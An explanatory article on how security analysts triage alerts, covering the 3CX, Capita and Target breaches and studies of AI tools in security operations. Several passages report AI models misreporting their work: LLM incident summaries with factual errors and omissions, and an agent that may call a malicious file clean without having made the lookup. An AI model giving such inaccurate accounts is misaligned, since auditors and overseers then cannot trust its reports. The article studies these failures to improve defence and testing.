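An auditor can catch this by grading the verdict and the reason separately, as the researchers did, but that takes longer because the auditor has to establish the true cause. A quicker test is to ask whether the reason would fit almost any alert from the same tool. For the two attacks, some participants gave reasons that would be equally true if the alert were false, either copying the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet", or writing that the security program had recognised the file as malicious.

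Analysts don't have time to write a full justification for every harmless alert. For routine cases, a SOC could ask them for one specific fact that someone else can look up, such as the database entry that identifies the scanner.

### Five properties of an alert that analysts can check quickly

The alerts themselves cause some of the difficulty. Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties from their interviews that an alert needs for an analyst to check it quickly.

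- A reliable alert depends on signs that are specific to an attack. One SOC had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database.
- An explainable alert shows why it fired. Analysts complained about commercial tools that gave a single generic sentence and kept the detection logic secret. If the tool also shows only the matched text and a few bytes after it, they may be unable to confirm that anything bad happened.
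- An analytical alert helps people pursue their own questions, such as whether the activity is still going on or which processes were running on the server.
- A contextual alert takes account of the organisation's circumstances. One analyst recalled being caught out by an absence of traffic on a Friday, which was normal given the customer's working hours.
- A transferable alert comes from a detector that the SOC can adapt to its own network. For example, a vendor could train a model to recognise malware, and the customer could then adjust it using local data.

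These properties can conflict with the need to catch attacks. A rule that looks for a few specific signs is more reliable but may be easier for an attacker to avoid. The researchers suggest combining several narrow models to reduce this problem. They did not test whether alerts with the five properties are quicker to check, and they framed their advice around machine-learning tools, which only two of the 20 people in their survey used.

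In the developers' case, a contextual alert could have shown the firewall rule next to the traffic it allowed. The analysts already had access to that information, so the alert would have helped by putting it where they could not overlook it.

### A procedure for gathering evidence

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, tried to improve the way analysts investigate. They worked with three senior practitioners to turn the four kinds of evidence into a procedure with 13 steps:

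1. To judge relevance, the analyst checks how specific the rule is, how old it is and whether the affected machine falls within the SOC's remit.
2. Among the other alerts, the analyst looks for earlier occurrences of the same alert and for different ones around the same time.
3. For context, the analyst reads the related logs, examines the traffic, finds out what the internal machine is for and checks whether its behaviour changed.
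4. For evidence of an attack, the analyst identifies the attack and its source, looks for signs of success and considers whether it matters to this customer.

The procedure sets no thresholds, so the analyst still has to weigh the evidence. In the experiment that found the 167% rise in the odds of a correct classification, five interns at a commercial SOC followed the procedure and five others worked in their own way. Each judged 80 alerts, 20 of which had a ground truth. On those 20, the interns who followed the procedure were right 92% of the time and the others 82%. The whole difference came from alerts that deserved escalation, where the interns who followed the procedure made 39 of 44 judgments correctly and the others made 29. On alerts that did not deserve escalation, each group made 53 of 56 judgments correctly.

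The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers did not assign people at random. The first intake of interns received the procedure and extra training, and the second intake was the control group. The tier-2 analyst who drafted the procedure apparently also set the ground truth, which could favour people trained to think the same way. The researchers did not measure how long the procedure takes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a busy SOC would have time to use it.

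The interns had to write down their reasons, and one intern in the control group missed an attack because of a bad one. The intern dismissed an alert about traffic to a botnet's control server because the traffic contained only ten packets, which was "below 50". The SOC had no such limit for this kind of alert. The number came from work on attempts to guess passwords for remote logins. If the alert had been harmless, the same rule of thumb would have produced the right verdict, and a check of verdicts alone would not have exposed the faulty reasoning.

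An intern who followed the procedure had a similar prejudice against an alert, describing its type as "never interesting for us". The intern escalated it anyway after finding a related alert that involved the same suspicious address.

The interns in this group also recorded their findings for each step in a worksheet, which would help an auditor. But Kersten and colleagues did not grade the written reasons, so it is uncertain whether the procedure improves explanations as well as verdicts.

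### Incident summaries written by a language model

Analysts could also have a language model write up their investigations. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 18 Google analysts and 50 of the company's past incidents, including malware infections and exposed credentials. Google's analysts end each investigation with a short summary, which other teams, auditors and lawyers may read later. The researchers gave the tickets, without these summaries, to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, and had it write its own. Fifteen of the analysts then read the tickets and compared the original summaries with the model's.

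The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They reported that the model left out important details in 35% of comparisons and made factual errors in 42%. Reported omissions were most common for malware incidents, at 62%. The omission and error figures come from the analysts' comments on why they preferred one version, so they exclude any problems the analysts did not mention.

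Some of the errors would seriously mislead an auditor. One summary implied that the company's defences had blocked malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another described a project's owner as working to improve security, which nothing in the ticket supported. In a third, the model credited a support engineer with a security analyst's advice. Omissions could matter as much, as when a summary of one leaked key left out the finding that there was no evidence of anyone using it.

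The human summaries had gaps too. Analysts noted factual errors in them in only 4% of comparisons, but praised the model's version as more complete in 41%. Some of the model's omissions may be due to its instructions, which limited it to two or three sentences without technical words or dates. That suits a reader outside the security team but not an auditor who needs to reconstruct events. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a SOC would have to measure this on its own tickets.

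The results were better when people edited the model's drafts. Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier tests preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons. The comparison may favor the edited drafts, because people wrote the originals during ordinary work and were perhaps in more of a hurry. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance.

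The editors reported correcting factual errors in 44 of the 75 drafts, or 59%. They had just read the tickets and knew they were taking part in a test. A tired analyst might miss more errors. Kramer and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that other analysts regularly review a sample of the summaries. The reviewers would need to compare each summary with its ticket, because a well-written summary can still contain errors.

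Writing the summary can also improve the investigation. One participant valued it as a chance to check that they had answered the original questions and followed up every lead. An analyst who only approves a draft may skip this check. At the SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an AI assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports, but analysts made the final decision and chose whether to use the assistant.

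A correct summary can also give a false impression of how the analyst reached the verdict. In the developers' case, a model with access to the firewall logs might have found the rule and written a correct explanation, even if the analyst had dismissed the alert because it felt normal. An auditor reading the ticket could not tell that the analyst had never considered the rule. To prevent this, the analyst could enter a verdict and a brief reason before seeing the model's draft, and the ticket could keep both.

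The record should also link each claim in the summary to the log entry or comment that supports it. When an AI agent investigates, an auditor can compare its summary with the trace of its searches. Tsegai and colleagues reproduced their agents' overall results exactly from 6,235 such traces. For the same check on a human investigation, the SIEM would need to log the analyst's searches and attach them to the ticket.

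## The 3CX attack of 2023: correct alerts taken for false alarms

An analyst can run sensible searches, record all of them and still reach the wrong verdict if every result is reassuring for the same reason. This is roughly what happened in March 2023 to some customers of 3CX, a company whose telephone software had more than 600,000 business customers. Attackers hid malicious code in an official update of its desktop app. Security tools correctly flagged the update, but for about a week some customers, and 3CX itself, took the alerts for false positives. The failure differs from the one at Capita the same year, where a correct alert went unanswered for 58 hours.

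### How the malicious code got a valid signature

MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* traces the breach to a 3CX employee who ran a tampered copy of X_Trader, a discontinued trading program. From there the attackers reached the machines 3CX used to build its Windows and Mac apps, so 3CX compiled, signed and distributed the attackers' code along with its own.

A digital signature shows which company released a file and that nobody has changed the file since. 3CX had released the malicious app itself, and nobody had changed it afterwards. According to ThreatDown's *3CX desktop app used in a supply chain attack*, one malicious sample carried a signature dated 3 March, made with a legitimate 3CX certificate. Apple had also scanned the Mac installer for malware and found none.

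On Windows, the installer also added an altered copy of a code library, ffmpeg.dll, which CrowdStrike (2023) identified as the core of the attack. The hidden code then waited seven days before contacting outside servers, according to CERT NZ's *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023).

### From the first alert to the confirmed attack

Endpoint software from the security company Todyl blocked a file from the update at 3:25 a.m. Mountain Time on 22 March, according to the company's *Threat Advisory*. SentinelOne saw a spike in detections starting the same day, and its software quarantined the app by default. The tools raised these alerts because the file behaved like malware, although they had no record of it as known malware.

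An analyst that morning could see a familiar telephone app doing something suspicious during a routine update. Installers often unpack and launch code in ways that resemble an attack. The publisher was known, the signature was valid, and the file came from 3CX's own servers. Sophos reports that 3CX users began discussing potential false positives the same day, 22 March.

Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, also saw an antivirus alert about the app that week. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, he said the company did not take the alert very seriously because security tools flagged such apps "quite frequently". It uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus scanners. None flagged it, and the company "just left it at that".

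Over the following days an analyst could also find other customers with the same problem. Darktrace's *3CX supply chain compromise* recounts that customers reported alerts from CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks tools. But anyone who checked the network logs for strange connections would probably have found none, because the hidden code was still dormant. Tech Newsday's *Admins urged to uninstall 3CX VoIP desktop app until patch issued* quotes the security company Huntress, which thought the delay might explain why some users had not yet seen anything malicious.

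New computers kept receiving the update in the meantime. *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (Thick, 2023) reports that SentinelOne first flagged the app at an Australian IT provider on a Sunday night, evidently 26 March. The app could still spread to the provider's telephone customers from late Tuesday afternoon until midday Thursday.

On 29 March, CrowdStrike reported that the signed app was contacting servers controlled by attackers and installing further malware. In a few cases, a person was typing commands on the victim's machine. A faulty detection rule could not explain any of this. Huntress' *3CX VoIP software compromise supply chain threats* (2023) records a request for help at 11:40 a.m. Eastern Time, half an hour after a warning appeared on Reddit. Todyl had blocked the file just over seven days earlier. The malicious installers stayed on 3CX's website until the evening, according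 to Tenable's *3CX Desktop App for Windows and macOS Reportedly Compromised*.

On 30 March 3CX warned its customers and traced the problem to a bundled library. It also hired the forensics company Mandiant, and when announcing this wrote that antivirus vendors had "fortunately" flagged and blocked the app. A day later CrowdStrike reverse engineered the installer (took it apart to see what it does) and confirmed that it was malicious.

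3CX's own accounts differ on when it was first warned. Its *Security Incident Update* of 1 April begins with a third party's report on 29 March and omits the earlier alerts. Galea had already told CyberScoop about an alert from the week before. An auditor who relied only on the update would date the first warning about a week too late.

### The evidence that would have settled it

| Evidence | Who held it | How long it would have taken |
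| --- | --- | --- |
| The code that set off the alert | The security companies, and customers who kept the file | CrowdStrike confirmed that the installer was malicious within two days of its warning |
| A comparison of ffmpeg.dll with a clean copy | 3CX | Perhaps a few hours to find the change, longer to understand it |
| Connections to the attackers' servers | Each customer, in its network logs | At least seven days after installation, then minutes with CrowdStrike's list of domains |
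| Traces of the intruders on 3CX's build machines | 3CX | Mandiant's first findings came 12 days after 3CX announced its appointment |

The estimate for the library comparison is a guess, but 3CX could have started the comparison on 22 March. Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* points out that a software maker is better placed than its customers to notice when its own code looks wrong. 3CX would have needed a copy of the library from outside its build machines, because the attackers controlled those machines. 3CX already scanned for malware before each release, but the scans had found nothing.

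Mandiant's findings took longer because it was answering a harder question. RH-ISAC's *Mandiant Initial Analysis of 3CXDesktopApp Supply Chain Attack* dates 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response* to 11 April. The 3CX report describes malware on the company's own Windows and Mac systems and attributes the attack to a group with links to North Korea. Customers did not need to know this to decide whether to remove the app. Showing that a program is safe also takes longer than finding one malicious part. One2Call's *3CX Desktop App Security Alert March 2023* (2023) reports that Mandiant cleared a rebuilt version of the app on 4 April.

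Most customers could not have determined for themselves on 22 March whether the alerts were correct. 3CX believed that the attackers chose which victims received the later stages and left the code dormant on the vast majority of machines, so waiting for the app to contact a server might not have helped.

A customer could still have kept the app in quarantine without deciding whether the alert was correct. In Microsoft's Sentinel, the accurate classification for such a ticket would have been "undetermined". 3CX already offered a browser version that, by the company's own estimate, did 95% of what the desktop app did, so for many offices a week without the desktop app would have been only a nuisance.

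### Why four reassuring signs counted as one

Corroboration means that another source supports a verdict. Verification means that the verdict passed a check it would probably have failed if it were wrong. The valid signature verified that 3CX had released the file, but it could not show whether the file was malicious.

The official download, the vendor's reputation and the signature were also reliable only if nobody had tampered with the software before 3CX signed it. VirusTotal depended on scanners recognising the file, but they have difficulty with new malware inside an app from a trusted publisher. Todyl's advisory, published after the attack was known, still included a screenshot of VirusTotal with no detections.

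Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes. A piece of evidence *E* changes the odds of an attack as follows:

odds after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* given an attack) / P(*E* given no attack).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 alerts of this kind is a real attack, and that each of the four signs is ten times as common for harmless files as for malicious ones. An analyst who treats the signs as independent divides the odds by ten four times and concludes that the chance of an attack is about one in a million. But malware that carries 3CX's real signature will nearly always come from 3CX's website and have its name, and if it is new it will probably pass VirusTotal too. After the first sign, the other three barely change the odds, so the chance of an attack is about one in 1,000. The analyst's estimate is a thousand times too low because it counts the same evidence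 four times.

Reports from other customers were also ambiguous, because a faulty SentinelOne rule and a malicious update would each have triggered the same alert for many 3CX customers at once. Alerts from three security companies were stronger evidence of an attack, because all three were less likely to make the same mistake in the same week. They still weren't proof, since an unusual but harmless installer can set off several tools.

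3CX staff have also taken reassurance from a lack of similar reports. In *False positive EDR System Alert* (Diniz), an undated thread on 3CX's forum that appears to postdate the breach, a reseller asked about an alert on a customer's computer. He could not tell which version of the app was running, and the antivirus company had not replied. Staff eventually marked the alert as a false positive because they had received no updates and no similar reports. They may have been right, but an attack aimed at one customer would also produce no similar reports.

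### Exceptions made after a wrong verdict

A customer who believes an alert is false will often restore the program from quarantine and set the security tool to ignore it in future. Elastic, another security company, told its customers, "Do not create exceptions for these alerts." It also warned that its alerts might appear only about seven days after installation, when the hidden code became active. A customer who made an exception on 22 March could have silenced a second, more serious alert on 29 March.

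It is uncertain how many 3CX customers did this, but customers of other trusted products do. In *Screenconnect installer flagged by SentinelOne*, an undated support thread about a remote-access program, one customer had already made exceptions in SentinelOne when Windows Defender also began to flag the program. He worried mainly that temporary exclusions would be harder to set up in Defender. The alerts may have been false, but he was discussing how to silence Defender before anyone in the thread had established what SentinelOne had found.

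An exception for the publisher's certificate covers every file the publisher signs, including any that attackers insert later. An exception for the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes with every new version, is the narrowest option, but even this lets the malicious file run if the analyst has mistaken a correct alert for a false alarm.

A SOC therefore needs to record each exception on the ticket that led to it, so that somebody can find and remove the exception if the verdict changes. 3CX decided to issue a new certificate for its app, but a customer whose exception named the old certificate would have kept trusting the attackers' files that 3CX had signed with it.

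### The cost of investigating every such alert

A SOC that fully investigated every alert on signed software would quickly have more work than its staff could handle. The table shows the workload if a fifth of all alerts concern signed software. It uses daily totals of about 100 and 960 alerts, both survey figures from Prophet Security, and 4,500, a rough figure from *The Long Road to Automating the SOC* by Activant Capital, an investor. The 15 minutes are typical of what *SherAgent* found for high-severity alerts, and the one working day is an optimistic guess at how long a specialist needs to take a file apart.

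| Alerts a day | On signed software | Work at 15 minutes each | Work at one day each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 5 hours | 160 hours |
| 960 | 192 | 48 hours | 1,536 hours |
| 4,500 | 900 | 225 hours | 7,200 hours |

Activant puts a normal SOC team at two to ten people, who together work 16 to 80 hours a day. Even the SOC with the fewest alerts in the table would need 20 specialists to investigate them fully. Some teams have time for the 15-minute check, but in 2023 an analyst would probably have used it to check the signature, VirusTotal and the forum, and then closed the ticket.

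Blocking everything without an investigation would also disrupt legitimate work. Ullrich notes in *Comment* that Microsoft Defender mistakenly flagged links to Zoom meetings in the same week as the 3CX attack.

A SOC can greatly reduce its work by investigating files instead of alerts. A bad update on 300 computers may raise 300 alerts, but there is only one file to examine. The detection tool's vendor can examine it once for all its customers, and it already knows what its tool reacted to. The SOC could reserve these file investigations for cases where a recently updated program's behaviour raises alerts and nobody can name a harmless cause.

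Reading the analyst's written reason is an easy way to find those cases. "Signed by 3CX and clean on VirusTotal" doesn't explain why the tool raised the alert, but "3CX confirms that its installer runs this code in memory, and why" would.

### Whether AI agents would repeat the mistake

Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that fast verdicts from AI agents need stronger evidence, and proposes four practical tests for agents before they close a SOC's alerts. Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, which advertises an alternative to VirusTotal and a software verification product on its blog, above the post *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers*. The company would benefit if buyers decided that a VirusTotal lookup is not enough, but the events of 2023 support him on that point.

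AI triage agents use much the same sources as the analysts did. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* treats looking up a file's hash on VirusTotal as a standard task for an agent, and warns that a model might call a malicious file clean without having made the lookup. Checking the agent's trace would show that the lookup was missing. In the 3CX case, however, an agent could have made the lookup properly, reported the result accurately and still been wrong. The lack of suspicious activity in the network logs would also have misled an agent that treats an empty search as reassurance.

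In a university thesis, Zane tested a system of agents that took an average of 233 seconds to investigate each of 60 real alerts. An agent that fast could wrongly dismiss the same alert at hundreds of companies before anyone started to examine the file. If it also consults old tickets, it may find its own earlier verdict and treat that as further evidence.

Zane's system has a second agent that challenges the verdict when an alert is severe or confidence is low. This could help if the second agent looks for different evidence, such as what the program did in memory. If it only repeats the lookups, its agreement adds no independent evidence. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites a 2026 survey in which 57% of teams that use AI in the SOC still reviewed every verdict, but a human reviewer who sees only a valid signature and a clean scan likewise has little reason to object.

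A buyer could test an agent for this weakness by tampering with a harmless program, signing it with a trusted test certificate and giving the agent a behavioural alert about it alongside clean scan results. The program should be invented, because a language model's training data probably includes accounts of the 3CX attack and the model might recognise the case. The agent would pass if it named the evidence it still needed and either escalated the alert or left the verdict open.

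## The Capita breach of 2023: a correct alert left for 58 hours

On 22 March 2023, security software at Capita raised a correct alert about an employee's laptop. Capita is a British outsourcing company that works for government departments and administers more than 600 pension schemes. It also sells the services of its security operations centre (SOC) to other companies. The SOC took 58 hours to disconnect the laptop, and by then an intruder had moved to other parts of the network.

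The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, investigated how Capita handled the alert. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) draws on Capita's internal records and its written answers to the regulator's questions.

### From one laptop to eight domains

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 March, 07:52 | A malicious script reaches the laptop, probably without the employee noticing |
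| 22 March, 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | An automatic message tells the SOC that it has missed its response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with a domain administrator account |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Security software detects malware collecting passwords from the laptop's browsers |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the laptop |
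| 28 March | Capita notices suspicious activity on three devices and takes them offline |
| 29 March, 09:22 | Capita declares a major incident |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data out of the network |
| 31 March, 00:22–06:07 | The intruder deploys ransomware and resets the passwords of 59,359 accounts |

The script gave the intruder two more programs: Qakbot, which steals passwords and often precedes ransomware, and Cobalt Strike, which lets someone control a computer remotely. Within four and a half hours, the intruder had a domain administrator account, which can be used to manage the users and machines of a whole domain (a section of the network). By 31 March the intruder had some control over eight domains.

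The intruder copied about 975 GB of data, including records on 6.6 million people. Most were members of pension schemes, and for some people the data included health information or criminal records. The ICO saw a high potential for harm but no evidence of significant actual harm.

Capita admitted the infringements and agreed to pay £14 million. The regulator, the ICO, had proposed £45 million, according to its *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). It reduced the sum partly because of Capita's finances, its help for the people affected and its admission of liability.

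The fine covers both the late response and a second failure. Capita lacked adequate safeguards to stop an intruder on an ordinary machine from reaching administrator accounts. Testers had reported this weakness in parts of the network three times since August 2022. One part of the company fixed it on 22 March, the day the intruder arrived.

### Whether a faster response would have stopped the theft

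The ICO concluded that Capita would probably have contained the attack by quarantining the laptop within an hour, or at the latest within four. The one-hour claim is fairly convincing, since the intruder needed more than four hours to log in as an administrator. A response after exactly four hours would have come only 21 minutes before that login. Nobody established when or how the intruder obtained the administrator's credentials. The ICO thought they most likely came from traces that Windows keeps in a computer's memory after a login. If the intruder already had them by noon, quarantining the laptop then might have been too late.

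Capita had a second chance after the quarantine, because almost five days passed before the intruder began to copy data. Under "runbook 5", the SOC's written procedure for this type of alert, analysts were supposed to find out how far the attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone did.

On 28 March the employee's antivirus scan came back clean, and Capita took the laptop out of quarantine. The laptop may have been clean, but the intruder had moved on to other systems six days earlier. It would have been better to check what the administrator accounts had been doing. Capita told the regulator that the stolen account should never have been accessing anything from an employee's machine, so finding such a login would have given an analyst a strong reason to search further.

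### One analyst and a one-hour target

Capita ranked its alerts from P1, the most urgent, to P4. The alert about the laptop was a P2. The SOC aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour but fell far short of that target.

| Month | P2 alerts answered within an hour |
| --- | --- |
| November 2022 | 26% |
| December 2022 | 23% |
| January 2023 | 19% |
| February 2023 | 29% |
| March 2023 | 25% |

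The SOC also missed its targets for every other priority level throughout the six months before and after the attack. These percentages don't show how long the late responses took, so 58 hours could have been typical or exceptional.

At the time of the attack, Capita had one analyst on each shift. The ICO considered three typical for a company of its size, citing studies of SOCs that handle about 200 alerts a day. At that rate, one analyst would have seven minutes for each alert, and three would have about 22. Capita's own alert numbers are blacked out in the published notice, so its analysts may have had more or less time than this.

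Capita attributed the delay to an unusually high number of alerts. In the first three weeks of March, the daily total was 22% above its earlier average, and the number of P2 alerts had doubled. But the ICO pointed out that the SOC had answered a smaller share of P2 alerts on time in December and January, when there were fewer of them. No P1 alert was open on 22 March, so the analyst had no more urgent alert to handle.

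The figures also suggest that staffing was only part of the problem. If the number of P2 alerts doubled and the share answered on time stayed about the same, the SOC must have answered roughly twice as many on time, which a team already working at its limit could hardly have done. The ICO named poor training and inefficient processes as other possible causes, and criticised Capita for making staff check incident statuses by hand.

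The automatic message about the missed target went to the SOC that had missed it. If every late response triggered such a message, the analysts received one for about three in four P2 alerts and had good reason to start ignoring them. Sending the message to a manager who could call in more staff might have worked better.

Senior managers already knew that the SOC was performing poorly. Staff had requested more funding in September 2022, and Capita approved it in January 2023. But according to a later outside review, the SOC often had only one analyst per shift until November 2023, eight months after the attack.

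### What the security software could do

The alert came from an endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool sold under the names Trellix and McAfee. EDR tools monitor individual computers and can also act on them. The ICO does not say in its account of the alert whether the tool used AI, so the case is not evidence for or against AI detection.

The tool detected the script within ten minutes, sent the alert to the SIEM and created a task for an analyst. The alert contained phrases such as "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", identified the laptop by its network address and referred the analyst to runbook 5. An analyst who opened it should have had little trouble understanding it.

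However, the alert stayed at P2 as the evidence grew more serious. The ICO thought a correctly configured tool would have upgraded it to P1 on detecting Qakbot or Cobalt Strike. Capita said it had not connected the script with Qakbot at first. That might excuse the original rating, but on 23 March the tool identified Qakbot, which was by then collecting passwords. The SOC took another 29 hours to quarantine the laptop. An upgrade at that point would have come too late to protect the administrator account, but still six days before the theft.

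The SOC also had no automatic way to isolate a computer. The ICO concluded that Capita had not set the tool up properly, quoting the product's data sheet, which advertises that an analyst can quarantine a machine with a single click. A data sheet is weak evidence of what Capita's own installation could do, but the SOC eventually isolated the laptop by sending it a quarantine command, so remote isolation must have been possible by 24 March.

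### Capita's objections

Capita argued that the ICO had exceeded its powers by judging it against an internal target that no law or contract required it to meet. Capita said it had set the target high to encourage improvement, and that its contracts with clients were less strict. The ICO replied that it has to consider how a company organises its security and what is common in the industry. It looked up 16 other SOC services in a government catalogue. Their advertised targets for responding to similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged 68 minutes. These targets don't show how often other SOCs respond on time, but even the longest was far shorter than 58 hours.

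Capita's objection does point to a problem with incentives. If regulators treat a missed internal target as evidence of bad security, companies may set easier targets or stop measuring. Comparing a company with its competitors reduces this risk, because an unusually lax target would also look bad.

Capita also denied that it had done nothing for 58 hours. In June 2025 it told the ICO that its software had stopped the script immediately, and that the SOC had then raised a ticket to remove the laptop from the network because it could not do so immediately. Capita's answers of April 2024 had not mentioned the automatic stop, and the incident log did not clearly confirm it. The ICO replied that the script had still run long enough to download Qakbot and Cobalt Strike, so there had been no effective response for about 58 hours. In its press statement, the ICO acknowledged "some immediate automated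 action".

The two accounts call for different remedies. If nobody looked at the alert, the SOC needed more analysts or a better way of managing its queue. But if somebody did look and could only raise a ticket, extra analysts would have raised tickets faster without disconnecting the laptop any sooner. An AI triage agent could have read the alert within minutes, but it too would have needed the technical means and the authority to isolate the laptop.

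### How the regulator reconstructed the delay

An auditor normally examines an analyst's verdict and the reasons for it. At Capita, no verdict existed for most of the 58 hours, so the ICO had to rely on other records.

| Question | Main records |
| --- | --- |
| When did the SOC receive the alert, and when did it act? | The alert and the incident log |
| What was the intruder doing in the meantime? | Microsoft's reports on its investigation and Capita's own post-incident report |
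| What should the analyst have done? | Runbook 5 |
| Was this the only late response? | Monthly alert numbers and response times |
| How many analysts were on duty? | An outside review from March 2024 |
| Did Capita know about its weaknesses? | Penetration test reports and Capita's answers about SOC funding |

The monthly figures let the ICO trace the SOC's failure to respond properly to alerts back to at least September 2022. The incident log alone could not have shown whether the problem was limited to that week. The ICO also found Capita negligent, partly because managers knew about the SOC's performance.

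The records clearly show the delay but reveal much less about its cause. The ICO does not describe what the analysts on duty did with the alert before 24 March. A SOC could close this gap by recording when someone first opens an alert and why any action has to wait, such as needing another team's approval.

Capita's changing account also shows why a SOC should set aside the raw logs as soon as it confirms a breach. Whether the software had stopped the script only came into question in June 2025, more than two years after the attack. A SOC that deleted its security logs after a year, the minimum that the SIEM guidance suggests as a starting point, would have had no logs left to check.

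The ICO could legally require Capita to answer its questions, but a company that buys SOC services has to rely on its contract. Capita said that some of its contracts contained no response times. A customer could ask for a monthly report on how many alerts the SOC answered on time and how long the slowest response took. If the report gave only an average, hundreds of quick responses could easily hide one that took 58 hours.

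### Target's unanswered alerts in 2013

At Target, one team escalated the alert and another failed to act on it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) adds that the company had several warnings. This staff report relies on press coverage and outside analyses because Target had not yet finished its own investigation.

Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. Its newer detection tool, FireEye, flagged the same server on 30 November and again around 2 December, both times when the attackers installed or updated the malware that would send out the stolen data. Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on 12 December. The attackers took data on 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million customers.

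According to Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), Target found the FireEye alerts when it searched its logs afterwards, and all of them came before any card data left the network. This seems right for the alerts of 30 November, but Senate Commerce Committee staff date the first transfers to 2 December, so the later alerts may have come too late to prevent them.

FireEye's alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff thought analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the tool raised alarms often. A clearer message might have helped, but Capita's alert was clear and still went unanswered.

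Target had switched off FireEye's automatic deletion. Experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, said most FireEye customers did the same because a false alarm could interrupt a company's email and web traffic.

Isolating one employee's laptop is much less disruptive. A SOC with a single analyst on duty could let its software isolate ordinary laptops after any high-priority alert, and require a person's approval only for servers and other machines that many people depend on. False positives would leave some employees without their laptops for a few hours. To judge whether that is acceptable, the SOC would need to know how many laptops its high-priority alerts affect each day and how many of those alerts are false.

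## Microsoft's trial of an AI agent that sorts reported phishing emails

Capita's SOC had one analyst per shift and could not keep up with its alerts. A SOC in that position could let an AI triage agent read the alerts first and close those it judges harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that does this for emails that employees report as suspicious. Each report serves as an alert, and most reports concern ordinary mail.

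Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how the agent affects analysts' speed and accuracy. Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in a favorable result, but he assigned analysts to groups at random and published enough detail for others to test his conclusions. One conclusion is that people don't need to review the emails the agent clears.

### Three groups and 25 emails each

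Bono drew 93 emails at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers found that 11 were attacks and 82 were harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts react when it is wrong. To create a missed attack, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "non-malicious" and attached a generic explanation that suited the content. For instance, he gave an email impersonating Microsoft 365 the explanation for a harmless email from Microsoft 365.

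The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious and could not change earlier answers. For each email, they had a folder with a screenshot, the source text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages and safe copies of any attachments. An analyst working in a SOC could also ask the recipient about the email or search the logs.

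| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Information about the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent flagged came first | None |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent flagged came first | Its verdict, a short explanation and its approximate accuracy |

Every queue held four attacks the agent had flagged and 19 harmless emails it had cleared. The other two emails had planted wrong verdicts, with an attack marked as harmless and a harmless email marked as malicious. This gave the agent 80% precision and recall, close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples. Bono paid analysts partly by speed and accuracy. A correct answer earned four points for an attack and one for a harmless email.

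In normal use, the product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. In the trial, all three groups judged the whole queue, and Bono later calculated how they would have done if they had seen only the flagged emails.

### Where the productivity gain comes from

With the agent closing the harmless emails, the Aware group would have found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group. The F1 score would have risen by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that 12% of the emails are attacks and that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the original 93 emails, which included 11 attacks. But an agent that catches only 80% of attacks would still catch all 11 about one time in twelve. If the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, the Aware group would find attacks 5.0 times as fast as the Control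 group, or 3.1 times as fast if a fifth of the emails were attacks.

Most of the 6.5-fold gain came from analysts not reading harmless mail. Ordering the queue and removing the cleared emails accounted for 83% of the gain, and seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for 17%. Bono could separate the two effects because the Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but didn't see the verdicts.

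The measure also ignores attacks that the agent misses. Bono calculates the Aware group's speed as

attacks found per minute = π × α / *T*,

where π is the agent's precision, α is the share of correctly flagged attacks that analysts confirm, and *T* is the average time they spend on a flagged email. The agent's recall does not appear. An agent that flagged only the most blatant phishing email of the week and closed everything else would do very well on this measure.

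The accuracy figures need similar caution. A perfect agent shows analysts only real attacks, so their precision is guaranteed to be 100%. The agent alone would also have had 100% recall on these emails, but the analysts confirmed only 88% of the attacks it flagged. With the planted errors, the analysts' review raised precision from 80% to 88% but lowered recall from 80% to 70%, so the F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the agent alone.

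The Control group's recall was 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that recall fell by four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and concludes that the gain in speed does not reduce protection. The trial was too small to establish that. When he set out his questions, he gave three points either way as an example of an acceptable difference, and his estimate is just outside that range.

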